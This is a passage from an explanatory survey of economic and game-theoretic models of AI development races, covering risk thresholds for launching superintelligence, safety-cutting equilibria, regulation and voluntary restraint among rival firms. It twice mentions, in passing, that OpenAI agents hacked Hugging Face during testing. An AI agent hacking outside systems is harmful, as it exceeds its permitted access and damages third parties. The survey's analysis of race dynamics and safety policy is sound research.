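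The same reasoning suggests that rich people should be especially unwilling to risk their lives for growth. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes a hundred times the American average should refuse 10 per cent growth if the annual risk of death is above about one in 7,000. If wealthy founders continue despite much higher risks, they probably want something other than consumption, such as power, glory or a longer life, or they believe the danger is tiny.

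Jones says he made up the annual risks, and he acknowledges other limits. His model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Many people think extinction is far worse, and counting it that way would lower every figure in the table. His models also leave out safety research, and including it might make delay the best choice. Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

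### Risking a life to prolong it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his argument on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live for about 1,400 years on average. For someone who wants as many years as possible, G is 1,360 and L is 40, so the threshold is 97 per cent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

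The 97 per cent assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, a rate that Bostrom also considers, his formulas give a threshold of about 44 per cent. He also gives extra years less value as life gets longer, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His coefficient for this effect, taken from health economics, is 0.26, far below the 2 or 3 that Jones applies to consumption, and by itself it lowers the 97 per cent only to about 93.

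These thresholds assume a choice between launching now and never launching. In practice, people can wait while researchers make the system safer, but some will die before the launch. The next table shows how low the risk must fall before launching becomes better than waiting, using Bostrom's formula without discounting.

| Years a person expects to live without superintelligence | Launch below this risk if research cuts it by 10% a year | Launch below this risk if research halves it every year |
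|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 13% |
| 40 | 19% | 3.4% |
| 60 | 13% | 2.2% |

So the old and the sick have reason to launch sooner than the young, and Bostrom adds that the poor and the miserable do too, because they have less to lose. Decision-makers' interests can therefore differ from everyone else's even when their own lives are at stake. A ruler with ten years left might sensibly launch at a 40 per cent risk, while most of his subjects would be better off if he waited.

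Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after a system becomes capable of superintelligence but before its full release, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, that pause lasts months or a few years. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that Bostrom's analysis describes what people want. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he expects that most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but it is hard to imagine a majority voting for 20 per cent. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Unlike a patient choosing surgery, whoever launches superintelligence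 makes the choice for everyone.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on a remote chance of immortality. If the highest acceptable risk is 97 per cent, a medieval king should indeed have used an elixir that he thought had a one-in-twenty chance of working and would otherwise kill everyone. Bostrom told another critic there that he was not defending this way of valuing outcomes as correct, only working out its implications because it might form part of a more plausible view.

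### Counting people who do not exist yet

That view counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss, and delay matters little by comparison. Suppose a successful launch would begin a million years of flourishing. Waiting ten years would lose 1/100,000 of that time, so the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this basis.

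In one of Jones's cases, giving the future more weight makes his planner accept more risk. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, the threshold rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because all those future people would also live longer. If AI does not change the death rate, the threshold falls from 7 to 3 per cent. But his planner can only launch now or never. If waiting makes the launch safer, future generations can still have longer lives and are more likely to be born. Concern for them then becomes a reason to wait, although people who die in the meantime lose out.

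### Same values, different estimates

All these calculations treat the probability of catastrophe as known, but a small error in that probability can reverse the decision. Jones's planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected loss in the first year is 2 per cent × 6, or 12 per cent of consumption, which exceeds the 10 per cent gain, so the planner never runs it.

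Estimates of the risk vary widely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun put the probability of doom below 1 per cent in 2023, according to the reference list of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Two people with these beliefs could care equally about the public and both accept up to a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, yet one would launch and the other would try to stop the launch. An observer therefore cannot tell whether a company that presses ahead cares too little about other people or thinks the danger is small. The company may not know either, since those who stand to gain most from a launch have the strongest motive to believe it is safe.

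Testing can narrow such disagreements, but perhaps not by enough. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes three tests 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk does so 51 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would still see a 41 per cent chance of the higher one after three passes. An actor willing to accept a risk of up to 15 per cent needs to know which level is correct. If several actors interpret the same results differently, the most optimistic will be the first to launch.

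## How a race turns into less safety: the basic model

A company that runs another round of tests loses time, and if it has rivals, it may also lose the race. Every precaution is therefore a bigger sacrifice for a company with rivals. Researchers were trying to work out the effect of this long before anyone had a capable AI system, and they began by comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

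Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress had argued that regulation could not slow it because countries compete, citing failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how AI and nuclear weapons differ. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong described three differences in more detail.

One is how much a small lead matters. A country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion would speed up all of the leader's later research, so a rival a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. If AI made research twenty times faster, a six-month lead would equal ten years of research at the old pace. Shulman and Armstrong thought the leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their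 first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and gaps that long would be more than enough. Fearon's doubts about this, mentioned earlier, remain unresolved. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, still considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance.

Another difference is the danger of development itself. Manhattan Project scientists wondered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely, and a more formal analysis, finished only after the tests, supported this conclusion. Because they believed the risk was tiny, the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a large risk. Shulman and Armstrong expected leaders to face this choice with AI. Everyone would share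 the risk of an accident, while most of the benefits of finishing first would go to the winner.

An AI treaty would also be harder to verify than a nuclear one. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout a country. This argument is weaker than it was in 2011, because frontier research now uses so much computing power that it is harder to hide. Violations would still be harder to punish. Other countries can impose sanctions on a state that secretly builds a bomb, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might soon be too strong to punish. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to reach.

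### Two reasons to cut safety, and one not to

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*.

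Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.2. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weaker team wins, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. μ determines how much of a capability gap a team can close by cutting safety. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by dropping every precaution while the other keeps them all. If μ is 5, dropping every precaution closes only a fifth of the gap between them.

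A team assigns a utility of 1 to its own success, 0 to a catastrophe, and 1 − *e* to a rival's success. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival, which is how much worse it finds the rival's success than its own. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity depends on the aims discussed earlier and is highest for an actor that wants sole control.

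In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. To find the Nash equilibrium, suppose that all the teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. One of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon). This has two effects:

- **Benefit:** its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which equals *es*. The benefit is therefore ε*es*/μ.
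- **Cost:** in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to succeed, by ε. The cost is therefore ε/*n*.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or full safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent.

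The two teams' best replies to each other show why neither stays at full safety. If one team expects its rival to take every precaution, it does best by choosing a safety level of 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is 0.70. The next replies are 0.62 and 0.57, and the sequence keeps falling towards 0.5. At 0.5, each team again wins half the time, but half of the victories are catastrophes, so each team's expected utility has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with many possible levels of caution instead of two.

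### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams choose lower safety levels than strong ones. The equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45 and one with 0.2 chooses 0.1. If μ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the level that every team chose when no team knew any capabilities. Strong teams don't choose more safety because weak teams' larger cuts bring the scores closer together, so each small cut in safety overtakes more rivals.

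If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ (delta) between the top two teams matters. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team concedes if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, again up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1.

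Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall probability of catastrophe.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ is below *en*, otherwise 0 |
| Own capability | *c*/*K*, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)*K*] if μ is below *K*, otherwise *K*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] if μ is above *e* |

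The next table works these formulas out for particular races.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
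| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Nobody has measured μ or enmity for a real race, so these percentages are not forecasts, and how they change matters more than their exact values. The risk is lower when capability counts for more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where this is true. Lower enmity also reduces the risk or leaves it at zero, because a team that would accept a rival's success has less to gain from beating it.

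More teams usually mean more risk. A team with four rivals would seldom have won anyway, so it gives up little by making its own AI more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only fairly weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which is less likely with more rivals. If enmity is 1, teams across a much wider range of capability cut corners, which makes five teams more dangerous than two.

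The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than teams that know something, and are usually safer. But knowing everyone's capability (public knowledge) is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own (private knowledge). At μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be more careful. With two teams, the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution a quarter of the time. At μ = 5, public knowledge is more dangerous because it leads to corner-cutting whenever the top two teams are close. Private knowledge does so only when every team is weak, which is much rarer.

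"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI researchers as close to the first case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That no longer describes the frontier well, since companies publish test results and can try each other's products. But they also keep stronger models in-house, as Brin's remark about Google suggests, so their situation is now somewhere between private and public knowledge.

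### When the better team can lose

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Shulman and Armstrong had included random variation in development times among the causes of risk in 2011, but the 2013 model left it out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck back in, for a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by some lead wins with probability

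1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

Luck generally makes the race safer, since giving up safety no longer guarantees a win. It can also reverse whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above 6 but safer when *m* is below 6. Much of the danger under public knowledge comes from close rivals competing for tiny leads, and both sides quickly become more careful once luck makes those leads nearly worthless. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and they respond to luck more slowly. Complete ignorance remains at least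 as safe as private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with new fields and high decisiveness with the last stages of a race or with well-understood research. They trace the shift from low to high in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and by 1944 they were spending 0.4 per cent of national income on it. If this pattern holds for AI, publishing capabilities should help while nobody knows which methods will work, and become riskier as developers settle on a method. Developers who believe that success is certain and close would cut corners even if they are mistaken.

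The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can drive a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly. The United States could see that it was close behind and hurried to launch its own. These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it. The cases are also better evidence of how hard states raced than of how much safety they gave up, which is the model's subject.

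### Changing the other assumptions

The 2013 model also assumes a single winner. Splitting the prize makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculate the effect for companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 each promise half, and value donated money at 60 per cent of money they keep. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls to 0.625. If μ = 1 and each company knows the other's capability, the risk of catastrophe falls from 67 to 49 per cent. When capabilities spread to rivals within months, the prize is partly shared without any promise, and the race should be safer than the model implies. An intelligence explosion that left rivals generations behind would have the opposite effect.

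Each team in the model moves only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race in which states repeatedly choose whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if hostility is moderate or if it is not very capable. If hostility is high and it is not far behind, it cuts corners, because that gives it a chance of winning that it probably wouldn't have otherwise. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, whereas in the 2013 model a close race is always the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public. A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also points to danger from those who are behind. Repeated moves can also make restraint possible, as in Fudenberg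 and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

In the model, safety only slows a team down. Some precautions also make a product more reliable and easier to sell, and competition gives companies a reason to take those anyway. The model is best read as covering the remaining precautions, which cost more than they earn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that safer technology can encourage bolder use. Suppose a state can use either a modest system with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe or a powerful one with a 20 per cent risk, and it chooses the modest one. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 10 per cent, the state may switch to it, and the risk it runs rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Further research would eventually bring that risk back down.

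A catastrophe can also happen before anyone wins the race. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during testing, and a losing team could make an equally bad mistake. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, both teams become less careful. For the two teams that know nothing, with μ and enmity both equal to 1, counting the loser's safety as much as the winner's lowers the safety each team chooses from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50 to 75 per cent. This happens because part of the benefit of a team's caution now comes when its rival wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 does not value that part at all.

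Teams may also care about catastrophe to different degrees. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about it than democracies do, and find that a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The democracy lowers its standards because it expects the autocracy to take less care.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone knows how dangerous it is to cut corners. Shulman and Armstrong expected those with the most optimistic estimates, or the most cavalier attitudes, to take the lead. If one of the same two teams believes that cutting corners is half as dangerous as it really is, and the other knows of this mistake, then in equilibrium the optimist chooses a safety level of 0.06 and its rival chooses 0.35. The optimist wins three times out of four, and the true risk of catastrophe rises from 50 to 87 per cent. The rival's better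 judgement does little to reduce the risk, because the rival seldom wins and has also cut its own precautions to keep up.

### When regulating a race helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that regulation meant to stop rivals from pushing each other into taking too much risk can make developers worse off. It used evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best reply. Developers race in pairs over many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost in each round and works at a speed of 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and works at a higher speed, *v*. Each round brings in modest sales, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, which they share if they tie. An unsafe developer has a probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything.

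When the prize is near, sales hardly matter. If everyone is safe, each developer gets half a prize. If everyone is unsafe, each still gets half, but *v* times as fast and with only a 1 − *p* chance of keeping it. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk before it spreads by itself. Imagine developers who meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often. Over two races, a safe one gets half a prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one. An unsafe one gets a whole prize and then half a prize, multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). Safe behaviour spreads only if ½ is greater than 1½ × *v*(1 − *p*), which means

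*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, fear of a setback keeps developers safe and regulation adds nothing. Below 33 per cent, developers are better off taking the risk, and regulation would slow them down for no benefit. Regulation helps only between the two, where unsafe behaviour takes over even though developers would earn more if everyone were safe. At a risk of 60 per cent, for example, unsafe developers earn only 60 per cent of what they would if everyone were safe. This middle range grows with more than two developers in each race, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. Starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, doesn't help when the prize is near.

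When the prize is a long way off, sales in each round matter more than finishing first. Developers then usually come to behave safely, partly because customers may abandon a developer they catch being unsafe. If the risk of a setback is low, developers can even be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that they would do better with less monitoring and faster innovation. A regulator therefore needs to know how near the prize is and how large the risk is, but experts disagree widely about both.

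However, the case against regulating low risks depends on who bears the harm. Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. At a 20 per cent risk, unsafe developers who are one and a half times as fast earn 20 per cent more than safe ones. If every setback also did outsiders harm equal to what a safe developer earns from a whole race, that gain would disappear, unless outsiders benefited enough from the extra speed. A faulty product may well do less harm than that, but a catastrophe would do far more. The warning about over-regulation is therefore much stronger for ordinary failures than for the risks that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

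Developers can also put pressure on each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model safe developers who can slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them, but who also slow themselves down by doing so. If the prize is large enough, a punishment that stops the rival completely makes safe behaviour spread throughout the middle range of risk, even if the punisher has to stop too. But punishment can also hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff with safe developers, avoid this problem in several of the cases they studied. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing unsafe behaviour only where there is a voluntary commitment to safety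 also avoids it.

These results assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates uneven networks, in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe behaviour was much less common in these networks, which reduced the need for regulation. A regulator might also influence the whole network by focusing on its best-connected members. A regular grid, in which every developer has the same number of competitors, gave almost the same results as the original model. The wider AI industry may resemble the uneven networks, but the few companies at the frontier all compete directly with one another, so they are closer to the original model, where the need for regulation is greater.

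## When rivals can hold back

Even direct competitors share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Several economists have recently asked whether this shared interest could make companies slow down without a government forcing them to. Their answers depend mostly on what they assume a rival will do when one company slows down.

### Racing when winning is a bad bet

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed gives a firm a better chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

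In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, yet the firms still race.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whichever firm builds it. Safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others. In a catastrophe, every firm loses 10, including any that stayed out of the race. Winning is therefore worth 4 − 6 = −2 on average, so a firm without rivals would not build AGI and would get 0. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out gets −6 on average. A firm that races has a one-in-five chance of −2 and a four-in-five chance of −6, which averages −5.2, so it does better by racing. It would race even if its own entry raised the chance of catastrophe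 from 60 to 66 per cent.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be one reason some AI executives warn of extinction while investing billions in the technology. They may sincerely prefer that nobody build it but think that dropping out would achieve nothing. They may also welcome rules that bind everyone, since they would then no longer have to keep up with rivals.

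In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety changes at the critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms can do more safety work as well as move faster, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A government that restricts computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms.

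More competitors do not always make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding others makes everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of risky activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player determines which levels can last. One economist worked on both models, so their results differ because of their assumptions. Advice to merge or break up AI companies should therefore not rest on either model alone.

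Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can sometimes make a race safer by committing to more caution, because its competitors then slow down too. Rivals have to believe the commitment, so it matters what they can see and how quickly they can respond.

### Two firms that watch each other

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change their speed at any time, choosing between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing as fast as possible). The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research has made safe, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm.

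Danger arises only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits forever, and the firms care about no other harm it causes. "Pacing" means developing at speed *g*, exactly at the threshold, where there is no danger.

A firm that races increases its own profits at a rate α (alpha) and reduces its rival's at a lower rate β (beta). If both race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β, and if both pace, they grow at *g*(α − β). Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ (lambda) whenever the leader is above the threshold. Starting on the threshold with equal capabilities, and measuring in years of current profit, each firm gets

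- 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)] if both pace
- 1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)] if both race.

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. They prefer to pace if the hazard they avoid is greater than that.

If *g* is 0.5, *r* is 30 per cent a year, α is 20 per cent and β is 10 per cent, pacing together is better whenever the hazard is above 5 per cent a year. The table uses a hazard of 9 per cent.

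| What the firms do | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both pace | 1 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00 |
| Both race | 1 / (0.30 + 0.09 − 0.10) = 3.45 |
| The firm races and its rival paces whatever happens | 1 / (0.30 + 0.09 − 0.15) = 4.17 |

Both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each controls only its own speed, so this shared preference doesn't make pacing an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to keep pacing whatever happens gains by racing, because it gets 4.17 instead of 4.00. Restraint lasts because each firm expects its rival to notice and start racing at once, which would reduce the payoff from racing to 3.45.

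At this hazard, firms can also keep racing because their rivals do. Suppose a firm with a small lead is on the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, or 10 per cent a year. In return, it avoids a 9 per cent hazard only until the rival catches up, so it does better to keep racing. A leader gains by slowing down alone only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

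These two boundaries divide the hazard into three ranges. In the example, if the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on whether firms expect each other to race or hold back. Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", a measure of how dangerous a race from the threshold would be.

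When the hazard is low, both firms are better off racing, though others may not be. This is true at 4 per cent a year, even though a ten-year race would then have a 33 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. An agreement between the firms would not help here, because neither wants one. Their decision to race leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to others.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 1 and 2 per cent, because firms then give up much less growth by pacing. But firms may not hold back if they start late. With the original numbers and a 9 per cent hazard, two equal firms above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, waiting would not be worthwhile, because they would give up too much growth and face too much danger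 from the systems they already have. Companies that think safety is already years behind might therefore keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold.

### When the newest models are hidden

Retaliation deters a firm from racing only if its rival notices in time that it is racing, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races for a year when *g* is 0.5 gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development. If its rival then starts racing too, the first firm keeps its lead and continues to earn extra profits until a disaster occurs.

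By the paper's formula, rivals can sustain pacing at a 9 per cent hazard if the detection lag is no longer than about six years. At 6 per cent, the limit is about ten and a half months. Above the upper boundary of 10 per cent, they can sustain it whatever the lag, because even an undetected race is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is only just large enough to justify restraint.

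One remedy is to let outside evaluators such as METR track progress inside the companies, which would shorten the lag. In the 2013 model, however, knowing rivals' capabilities could increase the danger, because a team can see how much safety it must give up to win. Here, that knowledge also lets a firm respond when a rival stops holding back. Which effect is stronger in practice depends on whether companies can act quickly on what they learn.

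The calculation leaves out one danger of secrecy, which is that hidden models can cause harm before a firm deploys them. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face during testing.

### The price of one more month

Gan asks how much the danger would have to fall for a company to accept one more month of delay. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In that period, each of *N* companies divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. One company wins a commercial prize, but if any company loses control of its AI, they all lose what they have.

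A one-month delay across the whole industry gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also adds a month of exposure to existing models. Let *V* be the resulting net reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. If *V* is 1 per cent, the delay lowers that sum by 0.01.

A company deciding alone weighs the following:

- **What it gains by finishing a month earlier:** it receives its profits sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*. It also has a better chance of winning the prize. When the companies are level, a month's head start raises a company's chance of winning by κ × 1/*N* × (1 − 1/*N*), where κ (kappa) measures how much early arrival matters. Relative to everything the company has at stake, this is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of the companies' combined value.
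- **What it loses:** its research causes only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month earlier adds only *V*/*N* to the danger.

The company is indifferent when the two are equal. Multiplying both by *N* gives the reduction in hazard it requires before it will slow down, which Gan calls the racing hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

In his main scenario, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month. A common rule that slows every company equally changes nobody's chance of winning, and under it the companies count the whole hazard. They therefore accept the delay whenever *V* is above *r*, or 0.25 per cent. The three companies would agree together to a month's delay that reduced the cumulative hazard by 5 per cent, although each would refuse it alone.

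When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months. The common rule that maximises their joint profit stretches it to 69 months and, as mentioned earlier, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. The rule would reduce capability research from half of all computing power to 0.06 per cent. If the companies could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the best rule would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

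These inputs are assumed scenario values that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The 7.5 per cent is therefore the amount of competition needed to explain an assumed race, and is weak evidence of how competitive the real industry is.

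Competition has less effect in a less alarming scenario. If a full-speed race has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule still prevents most of the risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. Competition for the prize then explains less than half of the difference on average, and the externality explains the rest.

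### One company's restraint, open findings and audits

Suppose one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 per cent while the others remain free to choose. In Gan's main scenario, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals' cuts are a weaker version of the helpful response that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors describe. If one of the three companies becomes only slightly more cautious, its rivals speed up instead when the prize is worth less than three times what each company has at stake apart from the prize.

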